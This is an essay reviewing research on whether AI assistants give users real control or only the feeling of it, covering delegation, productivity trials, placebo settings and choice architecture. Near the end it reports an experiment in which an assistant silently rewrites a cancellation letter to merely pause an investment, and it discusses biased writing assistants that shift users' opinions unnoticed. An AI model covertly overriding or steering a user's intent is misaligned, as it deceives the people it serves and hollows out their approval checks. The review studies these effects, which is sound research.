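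People seem to distinguish between doing a task and deciding about it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that participants judged separately how much work an AI should do and who should make the important decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for its own sake, so efficient delegation can still take away something people want. *Self++* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the user sets the goal and its limits, the AI proposes a plan, and the two revise it until the user endorses it. The user can pause or override the work at any time.

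The argument depends heavily on users being able to take back the tasks they delegate. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which is about AI agents that act through people's online accounts, makes revocability part of the definition of delegation, because without it delegation starts to resemble giving the account away. Permission to revoke isn't enough if the user can no longer do the work, but another provider may be able to do it. For example, a sailor who can't navigate by the stars can still buy a second GPS receiver. Competition therefore makes delegation safer, provided that the alternatives don't share the same faults.

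Users also have to notice when to take a task back. A sailor who arrives at the wrong harbour can see the mistake. But Dagmar, a lawyer in the Jigsaw study who used chatbots for translation, sometimes struggled to identify wrong results because they were so believable. The comparison with satellite navigation is therefore strongest for tasks whose results the user can check.

People also do not always think carefully before delegating. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group of Americans whether they would prefer to do simple tasks alone or with AI, and observed what another group did. The first group preferred AI for 33% of the tasks, while the second used it for 47%. For a handful of tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of about 2% of the first group said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group did. Some people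 may have been curious about the chatbot on the page, but the difference suggests that convenience leads people to delegate more than they expect to.

### What continued use can prove

If the feeling of agency keeps people using a system despite its errors, their continued use is weak evidence that they have gained control. Suppose, for illustration, that half of users have gained control and half only feel they have, and that 90% of the first group renew their subscriptions. If 30% of the second group renew, a renewal raises the chance that a user has gained control from 50% to 75%. If 80% of them renew, it raises the chance only to 53%.

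Continuing to use AI after an error can still be sensible. Someone who gets nine useful answers and one bad one may be much better off than before, and Rhonda was weighing drawbacks against benefits when she forgave the failed presentation. Beacock and colleagues don't show that her estimate of the benefits was wrong, though they acknowledge that some perceived gains may be illusory, or may consist of greater confidence without new skills or material benefits. Their sample can't settle whether the gains are real, because they recruited daily users and missed most people who had tried AI and given up. They also caution that interviews can't establish what caused a pay rise or a recovery. Google, which sells its own chatbot, funded the work.

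Two experiments show more directly that use can grow without a matching benefit. Yu and colleagues required some people to complete two tasks with AI and others to complete them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, even though people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer on average. The stakes were tiny, and the researchers measured only the next few minutes. Kirk and colleagues followed people for a month and found that relationship-seeking AI increased their intention to seek AI companionship, even as its advantage in ratings shrank. About 23% of participants grew more distressed at parting from the AI while liking it less. Relationship-seeking AI did not measurably improve emotional or social health. Training on ratings would therefore have rewarded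 relationship-seeking less over time, as defenders of satisfaction would predict, but training on return visits might have rewarded it more.

Leaving is also harder for some people than for others. When ChatGPT got stuck on a task, Teddy switched to DeepSeek, which solved it immediately. He was a confident salesman who had built his own AI tools, and he could compare two answers to the same question. Angela couldn't compare how her life went with how it would have gone if she had consulted a different chatbot, or none, and AI had replaced the friend she used to confide in. Leaving probably works best for people like Teddy, but people like Angela felt the largest gains.

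Companies also have reasons to keep users who aren't getting much done. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* adds commerce and advertising to subscriptions as sources of revenue, provided that advertisements are clearly labelled and useful. When advertisers pay, a user can be profitable without deciding that the service is worth its price. For business customers, OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) treats counting active users and renewed licences as the old way of judging software and recommends measuring "work accomplished".

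### What users can measurably get done

Recent trials suggest that AI gives people large, real gains on some self-contained tasks, but that people tend to overestimate how much time it saves them and that its emotional benefits are doubtful. The strongest evidence of a real gain comes from Argentina. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant and could earn up to about $18 for good work.

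AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.83 among more educated ones, closing about three-quarters of the gap between the two groups. Less educated people with AI scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than more educated people without it, so Charmaine's belief that AI made her better at her job is at least plausible. But everyone in the trial had the same goal, so an assistant that produced the same excellent email whatever the user wanted to say would have scored just as well. High scores alone therefore don't show that users had control.

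To test whether people could still handle the task themselves, the trial also had everyone answer questions about the business problem without AI immediately afterwards. Those who had used AI did no worse than the others, and less educated users did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. People who had relied heavily on AI did much better on these questions if they had also put sustained effort into the task themselves. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern in people who solved board-game puzzles with an AI coach and then solved related ones alone. Explaining their thinking to the coach correlated with better solo play (0.36), and asking it for the solution correlated with worse solo play (−0.22). Neither pattern shows what caused the difference, and both studies tested people after one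 session, not after years of delegation.

Using a capable AI system doesn't always help people do better. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical emergencies and lesser complaints. Given the full descriptions, three AI models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than a control group who mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew. AI users were also no better than the control group at deciding what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, but many users left out symptoms or did not include the right suggestion in their answer. The models are now several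 generations old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

Expertise seems to help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with AI got 77.5% of diagnoses right, against 32.4% for those without it. Medical students probably know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to doubt, though the two trials also used different cases. Anand and Idan (2026) found in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* that people who were better at questioning an AI system and checking its answers gained more from using it to study a technical subject, while grades and prior knowledge did not predict gains. The least skilled users gained little or did worse. If less skilled users also defer to AI while feeling more capable, as some of the less confident people in the Jigsaw study did, their control gap may be especially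 wide.

Programmers are a rare case in which researchers measured both the felt and actual effects of AI on the same people. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers estimated after finishing their work that AI had cut the time it took by 20%, but as Yu and colleagues note, it had slowed them down by 19%. METR (2026), which ran the trial, later estimated that newer tools cut the time by 18% for some of the original developers and 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect, but METR thinks the tools probably did speed developers up, possibly by much more than estimated, because some developers and tasks dropped out of the experiment. Developers' belief that AI saves them time may therefore be true now, but they also held it in early 2025, when it was false, which shows that they could feel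 the gain without having it.

In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff gave lower estimates of the value AI added than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake. On the simple tasks Yu and colleagues studied, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5. They predicted the reduction in mental effort more accurately, getting about two-thirds of what they expected.

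For emotional and personal matters, the evidence of a real gain is weaker. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem (health, career or relationships) or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, but their well-being had improved no more than that of people who had talked about hobbies. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one. One short conversation is also very different from Angela's months of use, and leaving a bad job may be a real gain even if it doesn't change someone's score on a well-being questionnaire.

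Help with a task may also fail to change the result that matters most to the user. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After statistical adjustment, the estimate favoured AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. Failures were also rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement.

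### Personal gains without institutional power

Beacock and colleagues found fewer structural gains than gains of any other kind. Some people used AI to translate job descriptions into simpler language and tailor their applications, and Koh felt better prepared to question clinicians. But participants generally did not feel more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Germany, felt powerless to change how AI would affect society.

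Helping someone deal with an institution can still have real effects. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) describes research by Sang and Bae, which found that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to write complaints about financial companies and that these complaints tend to get better results. A customer who gets a refund this way has more actual control over their money, although the company's rules stay the same.

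Some of these gains may also shrink as more people use AI. A polished job application helps less once every applicant has one, whereas Liam's door stays repaired no matter how many other people fix theirs. If ten people compete for one job and AI improves all their applications equally, each may feel more capable, but their average chance of getting the job is still one in ten. Trials that compare people who are given AI with people who aren't can't detect this, because the advantage they measure may depend on the second group not having it.

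## The case that feeling in control is good in itself

Feeling in control can benefit users even when they overestimate how much control they have gained. For example, if all the applicants for a job use AI, their average chance of getting it may not improve, but if they feel more capable, they may worry less while they wait to hear back. On this view, a gap between felt and actual control is not necessarily harmful, and a company that closed it by making users feel less in control could leave them worse off.

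### Positive illusions

The view draws heavily on a dispute about whether a healthy mind must see the world accurately. Many twentieth-century theorists thought it must. *Illusion and Well-Being* (Taylor and Brown, 1988) reviewed evidence that most people overrate themselves, their control over events and their future. For example, people think they have more control over dice when they throw the dice themselves. Depressed people often judged their control more accurately. Taylor and Brown concluded that such illusions seem to help people be happy, care for others and work productively.

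Taylor and Brown thought illusions help with work because people who expect to succeed try harder and longer, which can make an exaggerated belief partly come true. Suppose a task takes 30 points' worth of effort and success is worth 100. Half-hearted people succeed 25% of the time and confident people 35%. Someone who expects a 25% chance won't bother, because the average reward of 25 points is less than the effort. Someone who wrongly expects a 50% chance will try confidently and come out 5 points ahead on average. This benefit requires some actual control. If nothing the person does can affect the result, the effort is wasted, and feeling in control can help only in other ways, such as by improving their mood. They acknowledge that persisting at an impossible task can be harmful, and say the evidence on whether illusions encourage it is unclear.

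They also acknowledge that the evidence linking illusions to good moods is largely correlational. In one experiment they describe, people reported better moods after researchers led them to credit themselves for success and blame the task for failure, but that concerns how people explain results, not how much control they think they have. Much of their evidence on control and motivation also concerns people who believe they have control, whether or not they overestimate it, so an accurate belief might help just as much. Colvin and Block later disputed the whole thesis. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited*, defended it but said that some important issues remained unresolved.

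### Control in the nursing home

Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that nursing-home residents decline partly because they have almost no decisions to make. At a Connecticut home, they randomly assigned two floors to different treatments. The administrator talked to fourth-floor residents about their responsibility for themselves. They could choose, for example, which of two evenings to see a film, and each looked after a plant. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, and staff made the decisions and watered the plants.

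Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents had improved more in alertness, active participation and general well-being. Average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second, according to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness. These figures cover only 45 residents, with a non-response rate of 51%. Because each treatment was given to only one floor, the study also can't rule out that something else changed on one of the floors, such as the quality of the staff.

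The experiment also does not isolate the feeling of control. The fourth-floor residents had real choices, and a plant would die if its owner forgot to water it, so they had more actual control as well. To isolate the feeling, researchers would have to give both floors the same choices and persuade the residents of only one floor that their choices mattered.

A follow-up after 18 months became famous for reporting fewer deaths in the group with more responsibility, but the researchers had made a calculation error. Their published correction, which Hall describes in *Hotels and houseplants*, reduced the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.73, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. In a mailing-list discussion with McKelvie (2014), the psychologist Christopher Green gave the underlying numbers: 7 of 47 people in the responsibility group had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group.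 A difference between 15% and 30% in such a small sample is compatible with a large benefit as well as with none, so Hall goes too far in concluding that the treatment had no effect on mortality.

Another nursing-home experiment suggests that giving people control and then taking it away may harm them. In 1976 Richard Schulz reported on a study of student visits to residents. Some residents decided when the students came and how long they stayed, some only knew the schedule in advance, some had unannounced visits and some had none. Residents who controlled the visits did better than those with unannounced visits or none. But residents who only knew the schedule did about as well as those who controlled it, so predictability may have mattered more than control.

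Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents two to three and a half years after the study ended. The people who had benefited had declined sharply, while the others had stayed about the same. The groups were tiny, and the residents had lost their visitors as well as their control over the visits. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a source of felt control only by how people feel while they have it. An AI company can withdraw a model, or change how it behaves, after users depend on it.

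### Benevolent deception

Some designers think it is acceptable for software to deceive people for their own good. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, define benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers have concentrated on eliminating malicious deception and ignored the positive uses of deception.

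Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes experiments with rehabilitation robots that under-report how much force a patient is using, so that the patient pushes harder and recovers sooner. The false belief gives the patient more actual control over their body. A less clearly benevolent example comes from the 1960s, when telephone engineers let calls misrouted by faulty switching equipment go through to the wrong number. Most callers assumed they had misdialled and tried again. This spared them an error message, but it also protected the phone company's reputation by making callers doubt themselves.

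The case for placebo controls is strongest when little is at stake and users would endorse the deception if they learned of it. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) mention both considerations in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. People justify crosswalk and lift buttons that do nothing by saying that they are fairly inconsequential and provide a sense of control. One could argue that video game players would endorse fake power-ups because they mainly want to have fun. The benefit also has to be real, and in their experiment a fake slider made people only slightly more satisfied with a social media feed.

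Doctors have debated similar questions about placebos. A sugar pill can relieve symptoms, but a doctor who prescribes one secretly deceives the patient, arguably infringes their autonomy and risks losing their trust. The American Medical Association prohibits placebo treatment without informed consent, but in a 2013 survey cited by Hsu and colleagues, 76% of people found a placebo acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable. A doctor who followed the majority would deceive the roughly one in five patients who object, whereas asking for consent lets each patient decide. Designers can also rarely be certain that a deception will help a particular user, even if it helps users on average.

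Some placebos work even when patients know what they are taking. Designers could test for the same effect by labelling a button that does nothing as a placebo and measuring whether it still calms people. If it does, they have no reason to deceive anyone; otherwise, the benefit lasts only until users find out.

### Feeling free and being free

Philosophers have long discussed the contented slave, who feels free but isn't. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) imagines a tyrant who conditions his subjects to lose their original wishes and embrace the life he has designed for them. They feel free because they can do everything they now want, but Berlin denies that the tyrant has freed them.

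Berlin's argument is a strong objection to the claim that users who feel in control must be in control. It's weaker against the claim that the feeling benefits them, because the tyrant's subjects may well be happy. A defender of the second claim can also point out that a dead crosswalk button doesn't change what pedestrians want. The argument applies much better to an assistant that gradually turns an aspiring novelist into a contented writer of short posts.

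In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they chose, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought people had good reason to refuse, because they want to do things as well as experience doing them. If he was right, feeling in control can't be all that makes control valuable. But someone who thinks the feeling is good in itself can agree and still think it has some value, just as someone who would refuse the machine can enjoy a daydream. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in a 2010 study to imagine that they were already in such a machine, about half chose to stay, so some of the reluctance to enter may be reluctance to change.

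Philip Pettit's objection concerns the power others have over a person's options, which *The instability of freedom as noninterference* (2011) compares to doors. For Hobbes, a person is free if the door they prefer is open. Berlin requires every door to be open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit also requires that nobody have the power to close them, which is the republican idea behind Oberman's model of an adviser. Pettit argues that if a doorkeeper's goodwill were enough, people could make themselves free by flattering the doorkeeper, which is absurd.

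Even a setting that works may not make users free by this standard, because the company can usually remove it in the next update. A defender can reply that nearly every service depends on someone else's cooperation, and that laws, contracts and competition can keep a provider's power from being arbitrary. That reply is much less convincing for placebo controls, because users who believe a setting works have no reason to complain or switch to a competitor.

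### A test both sides could accept

Both sides could accept a test of whether a person would still endorse an arrangement once they knew how it worked. People who value felt control could accept it because it permits deceptions that users welcome, and their critics because it gives the decision back to the user. The test is fair only if the user also knows who benefits from the arrangement and what an honest alternative would be like.

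The answers should also come from actual users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that negative liberty is about how many doors are open, while positive liberty is more about going through the right doors for the right reasons. Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know people's true interests can coerce them in the name of positive liberty. A designer who assumes that users would endorse a deception if they thought clearly makes a similar claim.

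Even real answers can mislead, because a user whose goals an assistant has reshaped may endorse the reshaping. The responses of De Brigard's students suggest that people tend to accept whatever they already have. Researchers should therefore also ask people who have not yet used the system, and do so before the results are known, because people may forgive a trick that happened to work.

Pedestrians in New York would probably endorse keeping the city's dead crosswalk buttons if they were told that the lights change whether or not anyone presses, and that removing the buttons would cost millions, as 99% Invisible reports. The buttons barely inconvenience pedestrians. People who press one also seem less likely to cross early, although patient people may simply be more likely to press. But pedestrians might endorse the buttons to save public money rather than to feel in control, and a sticker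 saying that the signal is automatic would be a cheap, honest alternative.

Hsu and colleagues think feed settings that do nothing are rarely ethical, because people use social media for many purposes, including news, and one deceptive setting is unlikely to suit them all. Someone who uses a fake setting to see less of a topic may also stop looking for methods that work, such as blocking accounts. The setting would then make them feel more in control while reducing their actual control.

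Hsu and colleagues suggest some possible exceptions. A platform might ignore requests for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder, or falsely tell someone who has spent too long scrolling through bad news that there are no new posts. Those users might endorse the deception, but the platform could ask them in advance or openly limit what it shows them. It has a good case for lying only if these honest options would work much worse.

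The hardest case is an assistant that presents its own plan as the user's idea. Suppose someone says they miss working with children, and the assistant responds with a detailed plan for retraining as a teacher and calls it "your idea". The user may work harder at a plan they think is their own, as Taylor and Brown's argument suggests, and good managers sometimes use the same trick. But the user may also be less likely to question the plan or consider others. If it fails, they may blame themselves, like the callers who thought they had misdialled. They may also overestimate how well they could plan without the assistant. Most people would probably object to this in a career decision, but they might not mind it in planning a birthday party.

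The assistant could give the user a similar feeling honestly. If it offered three plans as its own suggestions, and the user combined two and dropped a step, the result would be partly the user's work. Someone who wanted encouragement could also agree in advance to receive more credit than they deserved, much as a patient can consent to a placebo. Researchers could show users who weren't told they were getting extra credit a transcript that marks who suggested what, then ask whether they would want the same treatment next time.

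## Can settings, menus and confirmations create felt control without control?

Whether a false sense of control is good for people matters in practice only if products can create one. Reports of dummy thermostats suggest they can, but most are anecdotal. In controlled experiments, letting people choose between identical options does little to create a false sense of control, but software that selects and words the options can steer people who feel free to say no.

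### Choosing between identical options

The best-known evidence comes from *The Illusion of Control*, which Ellen Langer published in 1975. In one experiment, office workers paid a dollar for a lottery ticket with a football player on it. Some picked their own ticket and others took the one the seller handed them. When the seller later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had picked their own asked for an average of $8.67, while the others asked for $1.96. Langer concluded that features of skilled activities, such as choice, familiarity and competition, lead people to feel they can control outcomes that depend purely on chance.

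However, a high selling price doesn't show that people thought their ticket was likelier to win. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski et al. (2021) point out that people may have picked a player they liked, or feared the regret of selling a winner they had picked themselves. They ran 17 experiments, most of them simple lotteries, with 10,825 participants and found that having a choice rarely made people feel likelier to win. In the first experiment, people who chose three numbers out of six rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.45 for people who received random numbers. Choice also made no difference when the odds were unknown or hard to work out.

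In one of the experiments, people also responded to choice when it helped them. Participants received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen their number. When the chances ranged from 10% for number 1 to 60% for number 6, those who could choose bet 25 cents on average and the others bet 20. So bet size could reveal a feeling of control, but it did so only when choosing a number could improve the chance of winning.

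An apparent exception came from four experiments that asked for a percentage chance of winning, in which people who had chosen a box gave figures about two to four points higher than people who had received one at random. This difference can arise even if choosing changes nobody's beliefs. Suppose a fifth of people think the middle of three boxes has a 50% chance of holding the prize and the other two 25% each, while everyone else correctly says one in three. If people can choose, everyone in the first group takes the middle box, and the average estimate is 36.7%. If the boxes are handed out at random, the average is 33.3%.

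To check this explanation, Klusowski et al. asked some participants for their estimates before they had a box. Between a quarter and a third already thought the boxes had unequal chances, although they had been told the chances were equal. People were also no more confident in their favourite box after choosing than before. In another group, 69% let chance pick one of four identical-looking chocolates for them rather than choosing one themselves.

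These results make it unlikely that a chatbot could create much felt control just by offering three nearly identical drafts. But they concern one-off choices between options that people mostly knew to be equivalent, and Klusowski et al. did not test the other influences Langer proposed, such as familiarity and active involvement. Settings in commercial software also have labels describing what they do, which gives people a reason to think their choice matters.

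### A slider that shuffles the feed

In 2018 Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a Twitter feed with a slider labeled "popularity" that actually reordered the posts at random. People with the slider were about one point more satisfied on a seven-point scale than people without any setting, and they easily found reasons why posts that didn't fit the label did fit.

Hsu and colleagues, including Vaccaro, found a much smaller effect. They asked 762 American adults to browse a feed for one minute. Some had no setting, some had a slider that filtered posts by number of likes, and some had an identical-looking slider that only switched between seven random batches of posts. Average satisfaction was similar in every group. The largest estimated difference, between people with the working slider and people with a randomly ordered feed and no setting, was about 0.13 points on a seven-point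 scale, so the placebo slider's estimated effect was no larger than that.

One reason is that only 28% of those who had the placebo slider used it. Using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, although the range of plausible effects just included zero. Averaged over everyone who had the slider, the increase was about one percentage point. The working slider did no better among the people who used it, which supports the claim that a setting doesn't have to work to make people feel in control, but the effect was small for both sliders.

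The link between felt control and satisfaction was much stronger. People whose felt control was one standard deviation higher were roughly twice as likely to be highly satisfied. The argument that optimization manufactures felt control depends on people giving higher ratings when they feel in control. If increasing felt control really doubles the chance of a high rating, even a weak placebo might be worth adding.

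The experiment can't establish that felt control had this effect, because Hsu and colleagues randomly assigned the settings but not how much control people felt. People gave their ratings after browsing, so those who happened to see amusing posts may have rated everything more generously, including their control. Participants also chose whether to use the slider, and people who like adjusting things may differ from people who don't. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, such as how far people generally believe they control events in their lives, but could not adjust for everything.

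Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users give another reason for doubt. About 60% of those who had the placebo slider used it this time. People who had a slider felt more in control even if they never touched it, but only those who used it enjoyed the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that having the slider made people feel able to change the feed, while using it made them feel that they had changed it. If only the second feeling pleases people, a settings page that nobody opens would do little to raise a company's ratings.

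The effect may also have been larger in 2018 partly because the placebo slider gave people some real control. Vaccaro's participants saw ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up new ones, so they could use it to replace a dull page even though it did not sort posts by popularity. In the later study, participants could scroll for as long as they liked within the minute.

Both studies used a slider that changed the screen immediately, whereas the effects of many real settings are delayed or invisible. For example, Facebook had a setting that appeared to restrict data to "Friends Only", but the company still shared that data with outside apps those friends used. A lawsuit followed, and Facebook settled for $5 billion. Hsu and colleagues cite an experiment by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein in which people with finer control over sharing their information chose to share more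 of it. A privacy setting that doesn't work may therefore leave users worse off than having no setting, because they trust it and share information they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

### Small adjustments and feedback buttons

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) studied how people respond to having a little control over an algorithm's output. Participants forecast students' test scores for money, using either their own judgement or a statistical model that was imperfect but usually better. Many rejected the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Participants were considerably more willing to use it if they could adjust the forecasts, and it hardly mattered whether they could change them by up to ten percentile points or only two. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process.

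People seemed to want some control without being very sensitive to the amount. A designer could exploit this by offering the smallest adjustment that satisfies users. But the adjustments in the experiment were real, people knew the limits, and they made better forecasts because they used the model more. They may simply have wanted to be able to fix an obvious mistake, and two points of adjustment may have seemed better than none. The experiment therefore shows that a little control can be enough to win acceptance, but not that people overestimated their control.

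Letting people correct a system that ignores the corrections seems to be less effective. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had 107 people check a program that supposedly detected faces in photographs. They told some participants that the program would learn from their feedback between rounds, and added a 45-second pause for it to "update", but its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. Those participants tended to believe the program was using their feedback (average agreement 4.71 out of 7), but they did not trust it more or think it more accurate than the others did. On average, participants thought it was getting worse.

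People can easily see whether a program has missed a face. In later experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues used a program that sorted textbook passages by subject and highlighted the words that had influenced it, so participants had to judge which words mattered most. This time people thought the program was improving when it wasn't, whether or not they had given feedback, so the false impression did not come from believing they had taught it. The researchers measured trust and perceived accuracy, not felt control, but the contrast suggests that people notice a lack of progress more readily when mistakes are obvious. Judging an assistant's tone or choice of emphasis is more like judging which words matter most than spotting a missed face.

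The most direct evidence on whether feedback buttons in a real product give users actual control comes from *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a study by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla's researchers recruited 22,722 volunteers to install a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos on YouTube. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of the site's own kinds of feedback or, for a control group, nothing. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos. This is close to an ideal test because volunteers in every group did the same thing and only the signal sent to YouTube differed.

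| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with sending nothing |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

All four buttons had some effect, but two were fairly close to placebos. Many users seem to have noticed. In a survey that accompanied the audit, about 39% of people who had tried to change their recommendations with YouTube's controls thought it had made no difference.

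A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, reached a more favourable result. It used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the home page on average, but had little effect on the recommendations shown next to a video. Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos during ordinary browsing, whereas the automated accounts repeatedly rejected videos on a single topic. A button's effect can therefore depend on how persistently someone uses it.

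Liu and his co-authors also surveyed 300 American users. Of these, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed, and those who did rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. People who have never heard of a button that works may well feel they have less control over the home page than is available to them. Their control gap would then be negative, and the best remedy would be to tell them about the button. Companies that want satisfied users also have some reason to do this, so neglect may explain as many bad settings as the pursuit of approval does.

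### Choosing from someone else's menu

A setting can work perfectly and still leave most of the influence with whoever designed the options. Choice architecture is the selection, order, wording and presets of a set of options. AI assistants create much of it anew for each user when they suggest a next sentence, offer three replies to an email or recommend one of several hotels. If all the suggested replies accept an invitation, someone who would rather decline can choose freely among them but can't choose a refusal.

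Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested how much optional writing suggestions can influence people. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. It suggested how to continue their sentences, and they could accept or ignore its suggestions. People who used the assistant argued for its side more often than people who wrote alone, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved the same way.

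In later experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found that biased assistants also shifted attitudes on other social issues. Most participants did not notice the bias or its influence. The shift was larger than when people read similar suggestions as ordinary text, so it did not come only from learning new arguments. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

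In one sense the writers kept full control, because anyone determined to argue the other side could have ignored the assistant. But the setting the researchers chose also changed what people wrote, and most of the writers did not know that anyone had chosen it. Unlike a placebo slider, the assistant did what people told it to do, but it also influenced what they wanted to say, much as Berlin's tyrant shapes his subjects' desires, though on a far smaller scale. Neither experiment shows how long the change lasts, or whether assistants that companies have not deliberately biased have a similar effect.

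People seem to base their sense of control on their freedom to refuse. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested the next sentence. Participants generally felt in control, and in interviews they said this was because they could decide when to ask for suggestions, reject them all, and edit whatever they accepted. They also liked that the suggestions were short and that the assistant did not push them. These features do give people control over the text, but Jakesch's participants were also free to reject suggestions, and the assistant still influenced them.

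Explaining the technology also did not help people use this control. Before the task, half of the participants in the cover-letter study watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it works. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions. People who knew more about the assistant accepted more of the faulty suggestions and handed in letters with more errors, but felt no more or less in control. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. This result needs replication, because in their eight-person pilot, the group with the fuller explanation accepted a smaller share of faulty suggestions.

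An assistant can also decide when to offer help. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of triggering an AI's help with sliding-block puzzles. One group of 22 pressed a button when they wanted help. Another 22 decided before each puzzle how long they could sit idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would then make. Each puzzle started with a $3 budget, which fell by one cent every second and five cents for each AI move.

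Both groups completed about as much of each puzzle. People whose help arrived automatically rated it as more helpful, 5.0 versus 4.1 on a seven-point scale, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. It became statistically significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had received help or how far they had got. These adjustments can mislead because the type of help may have affected both. Luo and colleagues report no separate score for felt control, but people in both groups commented that they valued having control over the help. One person in the automatic group described it as "a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely."

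People in the automatic group had reason to feel in control, because they had written the rule that triggered the help and could stop it at any time. Many commercial assistants determine when to interrupt without a rule from the user. The experiment doesn't show whether people would feel equally in control with such an assistant, or whether they would notice if the company gradually changed the timing to suit itself.

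### Approving what an agent has prepared

Personal agents, which act through a user's email, calendar or bank account, usually ask for approval before doing anything important, so the user has the final say. In the main experiment of *When History Overrides Intent*, 360 American adults imagined that they had invested $10,000 in a start-up and had used an assistant to help them write to other investors in support of it. A major backer then pulled out. All the participants chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their investment.

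For 60 participants, the assistant wrote a letter cancelling the investment, and 53 sent it. For another 60, it wrote a letter that put the investment on hold instead, and did not mention the change. In this second group, 45 sent the assistant's version, 7 sent a corrected letter that cancelled the investment, and 8 sent nothing. The full text was on the screen, and participants could approve it, ask for changes or decide not to send it. Asking for a different tone produced a tidier letter that still didn't cancel the investment.

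People who received the altered letter hardly noticed any interference. When asked whether the assistant had questioned their decision, they rated it 2.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.52 among people who got what they asked for. Assistants that openly raised doubts or asked permission to give their opinion scored between 4 and 5. People with the altered letter were also not clearly less confident in their decision than the other groups. The experiment did not measure felt control directly, but these answers suggest that most participants thought they had received ordinary help.

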